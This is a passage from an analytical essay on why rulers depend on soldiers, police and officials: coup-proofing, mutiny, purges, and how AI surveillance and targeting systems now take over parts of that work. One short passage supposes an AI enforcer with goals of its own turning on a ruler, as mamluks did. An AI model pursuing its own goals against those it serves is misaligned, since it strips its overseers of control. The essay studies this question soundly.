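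Xu was more senior than anyone who hesitated in Leipzig and took a greater personal risk, but he changed much less. In terms of the threshold example, his was the first refusal, and nobody with a threshold of one could see it and follow. The leadership had brought in troops from several parts of the country, so it did not depend on any one formation. It had also made clear what it wanted, so an officer in Beijing could expect the others to obey, whereas Hackenberg could not find out whether Berlin wanted him to shoot.

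In August 1991, a committee that included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB (the secret police) tried to seize power. It detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a small number of defenders. Singh argues, in Orbach's summary, that the committee had much stronger forces but lost the contest over information. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. A few tank crews had in fact changed sides, and officers of a KGB commando unit did not want to storm the building. The committee became almost certain that its troops would disobey and cancelled the attack at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

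The plotters never found out whether most of their soldiers would have obeyed a direct order. A ruler or would-be ruler can lose because he *expects* his enforcers to refuse, so the need for loyal enforcers may limit his power in many cases that datasets of defections would miss.

### Egypt and Syria

When mass protests began in Egypt in January 2011, President Hosni Mubarak's police fought the crowds for several days and then withdrew from the streets. The army took their place. On 31 January it announced that it would not use force against the protesters, and on 11 February Mubarak resigned and handed power to a council of generals. By the time the army refused to use force, the police had already killed many people. An official Egyptian inquiry later counted at least 846 dead in the uprising.

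Syria's army faced similar protests from March 2011 and fired on the protesters. Thousands of soldiers deserted over the following months, and some formed rebel groups. But most deserters were conscripts or junior officers who left alone or in small groups. The divisions that protected the capital stayed intact, and President Bashar al-Assad remained in power for another thirteen years.

Selectorate theory helps to explain the difference, because Egypt's generals had good reason to expect a place under the next ruler. They commanded a large institution with its own businesses, and any successor would need it, so they could drop Mubarak and lose very little. Many of Assad's senior officers belonged, like him, to the Alawite religious minority, roughly a tenth of the population, and they feared that a government of his opponents would dismiss or kill them. The loyalty norm (W/S) is only an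 average, and for these particular men the chance of a place was probably close to zero. (Assad's father had filled the officer corps with Alawites partly for this reason, which is one form of coup-proofing.)

This loyalty did not last. In late November 2024 rebels attacked Aleppo, Syria's second city, and it fell within days. On 4 December Assad announced a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers. By then his foreign allies were unable or unwilling to rescue him, and after years of war a soldier's pay bought very little. Units abandoned their positions, men left their uniforms in the street, and on 8 December Assad fled to Russia. A raise is worth almost nothing when the ruler may be gone within the week, which is consistent with Hume's argument about reward. Each time a city fell without much of a fight, the garrison of the next one also learned that other soldiers were not resisting.

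### Two recent refusals

Bangladesh came closer to the Egyptian pattern. In July 2024 the security forces shot at students protesting against job quotas, and the movement grew into a demand that the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, resign. On the evening of 4 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his senior officers decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The general was related to Hasina by marriage, and she had appointed him only weeks before, but neither tie kept him loyal once his officers no longer wanted to shoot. Hasina fled to India on 5 August, and the general announced an interim government, led by a civilian, the economist Muhammad Yunus. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in the protests and their aftermath.

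In Madagascar in 2025, after two weeks of protests about water and electricity cuts, an elite army unit called CAPSAT declared on 11 October that it would not shoot at demonstrators, and urged other soldiers to refuse too. Within days the unit had ousted President Andry Rajoelina, whom it had helped bring to power in 2009, and its colonel, Michael Randrianirina, became president. Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa (18)* lists this as the country's second successful coup in five attempts.

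### How much does the check protect?

Enforcers have often carried out terrible orders when they could have refused. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the actions of Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 mostly middle-aged Germans whom the Nazi regime sent to occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942 their commander ordered them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the village of Józefów, but offered to excuse any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men stepped forward. The battalion killed around 1,500 people that day. Browning estimates that perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the men on the firing squads dropped out or avoided shooting once it had begun, and they suffered no serious punishment. Their refusals did not stop the killing, because the regime did not need every man to take part.

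In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's laboratory experiment, *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer in a memory test, and to increase the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Twenty-six of the 40 continued to the maximum of 450 volts, past a label that warned of severe danger.

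Later versions of the experiment are more relevant to mutiny. When the subject sat beside two other "teachers", both actors, who refused to continue, only four of 40 subjects went to the end. When the subject did a minor task while someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 did. Subjects were more likely to refuse after seeing others refuse, as the threshold model assumes, and more likely to go along when someone else did the harm. Most officials in a repressive state also do supporting tasks while others carry out the violence.

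Milgram's subjects were American volunteers who spent about an hour in a university, where they had reason to trust that nobody would come to real harm. Some later said they had suspected a trick. A soldier knows that his rifle works and that his superiors can punish him. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how many soldiers would fire, though Browning's study of policemen suggests that Milgram's result was not just a product of the laboratory.

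Enforcers who turn on a ruler may not do it for the public's benefit. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls interviewing coup-makers who explained convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic, then learning that they had been plotting for years. He also found no evidence that officers hold back from a coup because the public opposes it, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016). The insiders who remove a dictator often take his place. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali came to power this way in 1987 and ruled until an uprising 23 years later. Worldwide, about half of the regime changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 produced another autocracy.

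The Egyptian army's refusal to use force against protesters in 2011 depended on who was protesting and what the generals stood to lose. The generals were not committed to Mubarak or to protesters in general. In July 2013 they overthrew Mubarak's elected successor, Mohamed Morsi. Six weeks later, security forces cleared a camp of Morsi's supporters in Cairo, killing at least 817 people by Human Rights Watch's count.

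Enforcers are therefore most likely to refuse a ruler when he needs many of them at once, when the targets are people they regard as their own, and when they doubt that he will stay in power. He can persecute a small or despised group with far less risk, because he needs only a few willing units as long as the rest do not interfere. The same mechanism can save an unpopular government from a coup or destroy an elected one, and it does not make a decent successor more likely. But it makes some orders too dangerous to give. Hackenberg could not be sure that his thousands of armed men in Leipzig would fire on 70,000 of their neighbours, or that anyone in Berlin would support him if they did.

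## How have rulers tried to make enforcers safe, and at what cost?

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, and if he weakens it, it protects him less well. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli thought that a skilled mercenary captain in Renaissance Italy would seek power for himself, while an unskilled one would lose the war. Rulers have tried to escape the dilemma through measures that make a coup harder, known as coup-proofing. Some have stayed in power for decades as a result, but many of these measures also made their armies worse at fighting.

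### Does a dangerous enemy make an army loyal?

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a strong enemy gives a general a reason not to stage a coup, because he would then have to fight that enemy himself and would lose everything if defeated. A ruler who enlarges his army to meet such an enemy may therefore be in less danger from it than he seems.

In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength s, which combines the general's skill with his resources. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1 and the enemy has a strength of T. A coup succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the army defeats the enemy with probability s/(s + T). Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and death or prison is worth 0. Attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

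b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

The left side is what he can expect if he fights for the ruler, and the right side is what he can expect if he takes power first and then fights the enemy. A stronger enemy makes both rewards less certain but doesn't change the cost of the coup.

McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with b = 0.25 and c = 0.3. With these values and an army of strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.20 to the general and a coup is worth 0.34 if the enemy's strength is 1, so he rebels. If the enemy's strength is 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal.

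A ruler who faces a weak enemy can still prevent a coup by keeping the army small. By the paper's figures, he would like an army of 3 against an enemy of 1, but the general will rebel if the army is larger than about 2.2. The ruler stops at 2.2, which lowers his army's chance of defeating the enemy from 75 to 69 per cent. As long as he knows how strong the enemy is, he never has to risk a coup.

A ruler is likely to misjudge the enemy because his generals usually know more about it than he does. If he prepares for an enemy of strength 1 and meets one of strength 4, his army has a 35 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. If he builds an army of strength 4 and the enemy turns out to be weak, the general rebels and has an 80 per cent chance of success.

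Piplani and Talmadge found in *When War Helps Civil-Military Relations* (2015) that coups are less common during wars. This fits the model, but it could also be because officers at the front have fewer chances to plot.

The general in this model either fights for the ruler or overthrows him. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that he can also stand aside and let rebels or protesters win. In the example with the strong enemy, loyalty was worth 0.125 to the general, half the value of his present position. If the enemy would let him keep more than half of what he has, he does better by standing aside. Paine argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save the ruler even when they don't want to govern. Such armies will fight for him only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite.

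The events of 2011 favour Paine's version, since Mubarak's generals expected to keep their positions without him, while many of Assad's officers expected to lose everything if he fell. Earlier coup-proofing had helped create these expectations, and Bou Nassif argues in *Endgames* that it shaped how officers acted that year.

### Rival armed forces

Arab states had 55 coup attempts between 1949 and 1980, and half succeeded. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) counts 15 successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad, Bashar's father, led the last of them and then ruled until his death in 2000.

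Quinlivan found that the rulers of Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia had each built a second armed force alongside the regular army. Such a force can help stop a coup even if it could not defeat the army. It only has to look likely to fight for the ruler, because other officers will then doubt that the plotters have won.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin found that coup attempts were more likely to fail where rulers had forces that rivaled the regular army. But creating a new force could provoke an attempt, because regular officers saw it as a threat to their position. The Ghanaian officers who overthrew Nkrumah in 1966 complained that his guard regiment received better treatment than the army.

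A rival force can itself threaten the ruler. When Hafez al-Assad fell ill in 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, a force that protected the regime. Early the next year Rifaat sent its tanks into Damascus in a bid for power. Hafez recovered enough to make him back down and sent him abroad. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group, which Russia's government had paid to fight in Ukraine, marched towards Moscow and turned back only after a negotiated deal.

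Keeping guard units alongside a regular army costs more than keeping a single force, and the ruler may be afraid to use the better of the two. Powell (2017) observes in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that the regular army often deteriorates while the guard units remain well armed and trained. The guard units could fight rebels, but a ruler who expects a coup hesitates to send them away from the capital. Powell argues that coup-proofing is most likely to contribute to rebellion in these conditions.

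It is also unclear how much safety a ruler gets for his money. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that coup-proofing can end a run of coups and keep a ruler in power longer, but that officers remain willing to attempt one. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) add that the best defence depends on whether the plotters are senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers. A ruler who has protected himself against the first group can therefore still be overthrown by the second.

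### Purges

Dismissing a dangerous officer gives him a reason to act while he still can. In 1971 President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who responded by overthrowing him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Within 17 hours Musharraf's supporters had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

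Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge when they are in little danger of a coup. In her model, officers compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance after the purge has taken effect. Suppose their chance is 20 per cent now and would rise to 50 per cent next year if the ruler did nothing. He can remove enough officers to keep it at 20 per cent, and the rest gain nothing by rebelling early. But if their chance is already 50 per cent and would otherwise stay there, any purge would lower it, so they rebel before the purge takes effect.

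A dictator who has just taken power in a coup is often in a safer position to purge the military, because few of the remaining officers want to remove him. Sudduth's records of military purges under 438 leaders between 1969 and 2003 support this prediction. Melnick and colleagues instead attribute early purges to a new ruler learning whom he likes. Both explanations could be true, since a ruler needs a reason and an opportunity to dismiss someone.

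A failed coup exposes some of a ruler's enemies and discourages the others. After officers tried to overthrow Muammar Qaddafi in 1975, he reduced Libya's ruling council from twelve members to five, then abolished it. He also stopped recruiting officers for their professional skills and brought in men from his own tribe. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, examined dictatorships in 114 countries and found that rulers took more power for themselves after failed coups, but not after failed assassinations or the outbreak of civil war. This suggests that danger alone doesn't let a ruler take more power, and that he also has to catch his colleagues plotting.

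The survivors of a purge learn not to report what the ruler doesn't want to hear. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, advised Stalin to treat reports of a German attack that spring as disinformation. Stalin had ordered the execution of several of Golikov's predecessors. The Germans invaded in June and achieved almost complete surprise. Fear may not be the whole explanation, because Stalin also rejected warnings from people brave enough to give them.

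### Relatives and minorities

Rulers often give the most sensitive posts to people who would suffer if the regime fell, such as relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the same religious minority. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, this raises the value of the general's present position, so the ruler can safely give him a stronger army. Syria, for example, sent its advanced T-72 tanks first to units whose commanders were Alawites or members of the Assad family.

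The size of the group limits how many enforcers it can supply. Quinlivan calculated that Alawites made up 12 per cent of Syria's population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 people, but a government forcibly keeping order during an internal conflict may need 20, as Britain did in Northern Ireland. Even a fully mobilised minority could therefore struggle to suppress a large revolt alone.

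Families and tribes are smaller still. Quinlivan estimated that a community needs more than 70,000 people to supply the 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers of one army division. Saddam Hussein's tribe had a little over 20,000 people, or 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population. It could provide commanders and bodyguards, but he had to fill the ranks with other Iraqis.

People a ruler excludes from government have fewer opportunities to stage a coup but may start a civil war instead. In *The Enemy Within* (2011), a study of sub-Saharan Africa, Philip Roessler argues that rulers accept this trade-off because rebels in the provinces threaten them less than rivals inside the government.

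### Loyal officers or good ones?

A ruler may also prefer subordinates who are not very clever. One reason, given by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), is that a competent vizier (a chief minister or other close deputy) can tell which plots are likely to succeed, so he knows when he would gain by betraying the ruler.

Suppose a plotter offers the vizier 10 if the plot succeeds, and half of such plots would succeed with his help. A vizier who can't tell which plots would succeed values the offer at 5, so the ruler can keep him loyal for a little more. A vizier who recognises a plot that would succeed will want more than 10 to refuse it. The ruler saves money by hiring the less perceptive man, but that man will also misjudge real dangers. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the model's two creators called it a "toy model",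 useful for showing roughly how things work but not for precise forecasts.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, links a subordinate's loyalty to his prospects under the next ruler. A talented official has better prospects, so he has less to lose when the current ruler falls. In selectorate theory's terms, his chance of a place in the new coalition is well above the average of W/S, while a mediocre favourite's is well below it.

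McMahon and Slantchev reject the trade-off. In their model, skill is free but weapons cost money, so a ruler who fears an able general should keep him and give him fewer tanks. They looked at what happened to 27 senior Iraqi commanders after the war with Iran ended in 1988. Within about two years, 19 had kept their posts or been promoted, two had retired and two had died. They could not trace the other four, but even if Saddam had purged them all, he would have kept 76 per cent of the commanders still alive.

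This is evidence against the idea that dictators always get rid of good generals after a war. But it comes from one country, and Saddam had already had a long time to judge the loyalty of commanders who served him throughout the war. Taking away a general's tanks makes a coup harder, but it doesn't solve Paine's problem, because the general keeps his skill, which the next ruler may want.

These precautions weaken armies in battle. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge compares the armies of North and South Vietnam, and those of Iran and Iraq. Rulers who fear coups promote officers for political loyalty, restrict realistic training, make commanders wait for orders from the top and discourage them from communicating with one another. These measures make it harder for officers to conspire, but they also limit the training, initiative and communication an army needs to fight well.

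Iraq is her most revealing case because its practices changed during a single war. Its early offensives against Iran were slow and clumsy. In 1986, after Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula, Saddam allowed parts of his army to train seriously and gave their commanders more freedom. In April 1988 these units retook the peninsula in less than two days. Better organisation does not explain the whole improvement, because Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq was making heavy use of chemical weapons. But weapons alone were not enough, since Iraq had also been well armed in 1980 and had fought badly.

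### Divided secret police

Secret police can overthrow a ruler too, so many rulers have several agencies that watch the army and one another. Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that this makes repression bloodier. Agencies that compete for the ruler's favour hide information from one another, so they know less about who is plotting and attack more people who are not. They also have an incentive to prove their zeal. Officers recruited from a narrow group have fewer contacts in the rest of the population and less sympathy for it.

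Greitens compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek put his competing agencies under more unified control in the 1950s, and state violence declined. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos made his security forces more divided and more exclusive, and violence increased. A comparison of three countries can't rule out other causes, since a ruler who feels increasingly threatened may both divide his police and order more killings. Still, it is plausible that divided and exclusive security forces are more violent. If so, ordinary people suffer much of the harm when a ruler protects himself from his own officials this way.

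Dividing enforcers into rival groups doesn't reliably protect a ruler either. In October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a private dinner. He also shot Park's chief bodyguard, who was Kim's main rival for the president's confidence.

### Slave soldiers, palace guards and mercenaries

Several rulers tried to make soldiers loyal by cutting them off from everyone else. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, bought large numbers of boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea. His officers converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and then freed them. These mamluks had no relatives in Egypt and owed their careers to the man who had bought them. Their sons usually could not join the elite regiments, so each generation of soldiers had to come from abroad.

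The system produced soldiers good enough to defeat a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in 1260, but it did not make them obedient. Al-Salih died in 1249, and the following spring his mamluks murdered his son and successor, Turanshah, who had begun to promote his own followers over them. They then took the throne, and mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. The training had removed the boys' old ties, but those who trained together became loyal to one another. They were also grateful to al-Salih personally, but that gratitude did not extend to his son.

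An earlier failure came in 861, when Turkish slave soldiers murdered the Abbasid caliph al-Mutawakkil at Samarra, in Iraq. Over the next nine years they installed four more caliphs and killed at least three of them. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013), Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney found that rulers' reigns in the Muslim world came to be shorter than those in western Europe, and they attribute this partly to the use of slave soldiers. The two regions differed in many other ways, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that slave soldiers shortened reigns.

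The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them and trained the ablest as officials and many others as Janissaries, an elite infantry corps. Early Janissaries lived in barracks and could not marry. By the seventeenth century many had wives and businesses to protect, and their sons were joining the corps. In 1622 they rebelled against Sultan Osman II, who was rumoured to be planning a new army to replace them, and the rebels killed him. They helped to depose Selim III in 1807 after he had built such an army. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826, but he depended on another armed force, his artillery, to shell its barracks.

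Rome's Praetorian Guard was much less isolated. Augustus recruited it mainly in Italy and gave it better pay and shorter service than the legions. The guard learned to use its closeness to the emperor to get money. After some of its officers killed Caligula in AD 41, the guard proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor, and he promised each man 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. In 193 the guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline them, and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won by offering 25,000 sesterces a man, but he ruled for only nine weeks because the frontier legions backed their own candidates.

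Some rulers have hired foreign mercenaries, who depend heavily on their employer because they have few local allies and would find it hard to govern the country themselves. When a crowd attacked the French king's palace in August 1792, many of the National Guardsmen there changed sides, while his Swiss Guards fought until he ordered them to stop. About 600 of the roughly 900 Swiss Guards died. But mercenaries can rebel if they aren't paid. After Carthage lost a war to Rome in 241 BC, it could not pay its foreign troops in full, and they rebelled for more than three years and almost destroyed it.

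Mamluks are the closest precedent for an enforcer whose loyalty comes from training, and they show that isolation and training can produce great skill without lasting obedience. They wanted rank, money and safety, and training did not remove those wants. The analogy would not hold for an AI agent with no interests, which would want none of these things and which a ruler could leave to his heir by changing its instructions. If an AI system did have goals of its own, the mamluks would be a relevant warning.

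### What a ruler could save

If his enforcers had no interests, a ruler could avoid most of what human loyalty costs him:

- Pay: he would not have to outbid challengers or reward a guard for leaving him alive. Machines would still cost money to build and run.
- Lost competence: he could use the most capable enforcers, train them fully and let them communicate, because their skill would not help them to betray him.
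- Duplicated forces: he would not need a second army to watch the first, or a third agency to watch both, and he could send his best units wherever the fighting was.
- Distorted information: an enforcer with no career or life to protect would have no motive to flatter him or hide bad news, though its reports could still be wrong.

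## How much of the enforcers' work do machines do today?

A ruler can make these savings only if machines can do his enforcers' work. That work includes at least seven tasks, and by late 2026 AI had got much further with some of them than with others:

| Task | What AI does | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Searches camera footage and online messages | Informing on neighbours and colleagues, visiting homes |
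| Identifying | Matches faces to records, suggests military targets | Checking the matches, keeping the records up to date |
| Deciding | Ranks options and, in some weapons, picks the target | Setting the aims, approving most strikes and arrests |
| Administering | Drafts documents, sends notices, blocks permits | Checking, signing, handling unusual cases |
| Arresting | Helps police find the person | Making the arrest, holding the prisoner |
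| Guarding | Detects intruders | Stopping them |
| Fighting | Steers some drones when their pilots lose contact | Supplying the drones, holding ground |

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on watching and identifying people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

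When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the technology works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so the places with the most facial recognition might also have the most protests, even if the technology prevents some. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but isn't under police control. If facial recognition works, weather that favours protest should produce less unrest in prefectures whose police already have more of the technology.

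Beraja and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of police AI cut the weather's effect on protests by about a quarter, and the same increase in AI and cameras together cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This last finding makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run places having both more software and fewer protests. The result is not very strong statistically, since the simplest version narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

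A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reached a similar conclusion from different data. It used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in Chinese cities and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. In cities with cameras but no facial recognition, protests were rarer within about 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, but the city's total did not reliably fall. These are correlations, but a plausible explanation is that police can use facial recognition to identify people in a crowd seen on camera and visit the organisers before the next protest.

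### Fewer patrols, more prisoners

Somebody still has to make those visits, but Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is the clearest sign that AI has reduced the need for one kind of enforcer. However, the finding covers only recruitment, which averaged about 59 officers per prefecture each year, not the size of the whole force.

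Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that surveillance leads rulers to rely more on arrests, even though it might be expected to frighten people into obedience. A ruler who can't tell his determined opponents from mildly discontented people has to use public services to keep the discontented from joining the opponents. If he can identify the opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

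Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had completed this first phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Xu compared how much the two groups changed. Counties in the early prefectures later spent 11.6 per cent more on public security than the others, although two other methods gave estimates of 3.6 and 6.9 per cent. The early counties' spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly.

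The next phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Police there arrested about 0.1 more political activists per county each year than police elsewhere, an increase of roughly three-quarters relative to the average of 0.13.

Some of the extra spending may have paid for the surveillance system itself, but that can't explain the extra prisoners. The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017, and Xu suggests the police may have already arrested most dissidents or the rest had learned to hide. Much of this surveillance also predated modern facial recognition. Still, Xu's results suggest that digital surveillance directs physical repression rather than replacing it. The results are compatible with the fall in police hiring, because a smaller force can arrest more of a ruler's opponents if it knows who they are.

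Software has also not replaced informers, who can report a conversation in a kitchen that has no camera. In an interview with the journalist Rachel Cheung (2024) about his book *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the Chinese party-state's control depends less on facial recognition than on its large network of people.

Informers may do more damage to a society than software does, however. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance was less likely to reduce their trust in one another or their belief in the regime's legitimacy. This gives a ruler a reason to prefer it even when informers are cheap. But *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*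 (Chen and Zhan) finds that its effect on everyday obedience in China fades as citizens reassess the risk of breaking the rules. Cameras may therefore deter people only while they expect the police to respond.

### Choosing targets in war

Armies also use AI to find more targets than their staff could find alone. According to Arab News, Israeli analysts reportedly went from identifying about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day during the war in Gaza, with the help of several AI systems. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* reports that Maven ran on Anthropic's Claude and helped suggest and rank targets.

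Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that humans would always decide what to shoot. But they may have very little time to decide. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days. The same work took weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

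An American strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 168 people, most of them children. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) cites reports that an algorithm picked the target, allegedly from outdated information, and that the people checking it missed the mistake. The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike.

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when an early-warning system reported five American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds, so he broke protocol and declined to report the alert as a confirmed strike. The system had mistaken reflected sunlight for missile launches. An officer working through a thousand targets has less time to doubt each one, so an army could require human approval for every strike and still lose much of the protection that human doubt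 provides.

Some weapons now also select their own targets. Drone pilots in Ukraine usually steer by radio, which Russian forces try to jam. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when their radio signal is jammed. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. Cole and Wilkinson write that this was reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine.

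The US Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets to accompany its fighters. Prototypes from the companies General Atomics and Anduril first flew in 2025. A fighter pilot would assign tasks to several of these jets while software flew them, so an air force could put more aircraft in the air without training more pilots. It would still need ground crews to arm and repair them. Ukraine still needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers, even though its war is heavily automated. According to POST, the British Parliament's research service, the Ukrainian government claims that its battlefield software, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

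NATO governments disagree about how much human control to keep. Semafor reported in June 2026 that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other members were having similar debates. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

Britain's official position is still that people must be involved when a weapon selects and attacks a target. The defence minister Luke Pollard repeated this to Parliament, UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports. But the policy requires only as much involvement as the context calls for, and Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims were "vague to the point of meaninglessness". International rules are no stricter. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* relays a Washington Post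 report that the two countries had a draft UN text changed so that it no longer required a person to verify a target chosen by AI before a strike.

### Policing at close quarters

A weapon that works against a foreign army may be of little use for governing a population. A drone attacking a tank in open country only has to destroy it, but police usually have to find one person among many, take him alive and keep him in custody. A ruler could use armed drones to terrorise a rebellious district, but indiscriminate killing may drive the survivors to join the rebels.

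Robots have shown far less ability in this kind of work. In 2023 New York's police tested a wheeled security robot in the Times Square subway station. It could film passengers but could not climb stairs, and officers accompanied it on its rounds. The police withdrew it after a few months.

Guarding is easier to automate because the place being guarded does not move, but machines can fail there too if few people are there to back them up. Before October 2023, Israel guarded its Gaza border with cameras, sensors and machine guns that soldiers fired remotely. On 7 October, Hamas disabled many of these with explosives dropped from small drones, then broke through the fence in dozens of places. It took hours for enough soldiers to arrive.

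### Officials and software

An official who dislikes an order can delay it, ask for written instructions or find a legal objection. Software that automatically carries out the order removes this opportunity.

Even simple software can do some of this work. In 2016 Australia's welfare agency began using an automated system that estimated people's fortnightly earnings from their annual income and told many of them that they owed money. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year, while the automated system sent out about 20,000 notices a week. The calculation had no legal basis, and the government eventually abandoned the scheme and repaid the money. Lawyers and recipients had to establish that the debts were often wrong, which a careful clerk might have noticed at the start.

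A Chinese case was more openly political. In June 2022 customers of several rural banks who could not withdraw their savings planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Officials there switched the Covid health codes on 1,317 customers' phones to red, which barred them from public transport and most public buildings. A few people with access to a database did work that might otherwise have taken hundreds of police at railway stations. But the measure caused a national scandal, and five officials were punished. In July hundreds of customers protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and a large group of men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away.

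Language models are now entering more senior offices, where they draft and summarise documents, but it can be hard to find out how much of this work they do. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that Britain's Ministry of Defence, responding to a freedom of information request, said it keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents. The ministry leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. These officials can still object to a policy, but one who relies on an AI summary may never see the detail that would have made him object.

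### What a ruler still needs people for

Among enforcers, AI has most clearly begun to reduce the number of patrol officers, though the only evidence for this comes from recruitment in China. Automation has also taken over some routine decisions from clerks. So far, AI has mainly given secret police, intelligence analysts and military commanders better information, so the same number of people can find many more targets. It has not replaced the people who make arrests, stop intruders or hold territory.

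Better information can still make a ruler less dependent on these people, because he may need fewer of them at once. The East German authorities would have needed thousands of armed men to obey if they had tried to stop the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989 by force, but only a few dozen to arrest the organisers at home, a few each night. The arrests would not have required ordering soldiers to fire on their neighbours, so no soldier could have set an example by refusing.

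East Germany also shows the limits of this strategy. Its secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. The police had arrested demonstrators in Leipzig that September. AI might have found more of the organisers, and sooner. But the marches kept growing, and the government could not stop them without men willing to shoot.

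## Why might obedient AI copies end the dependence?

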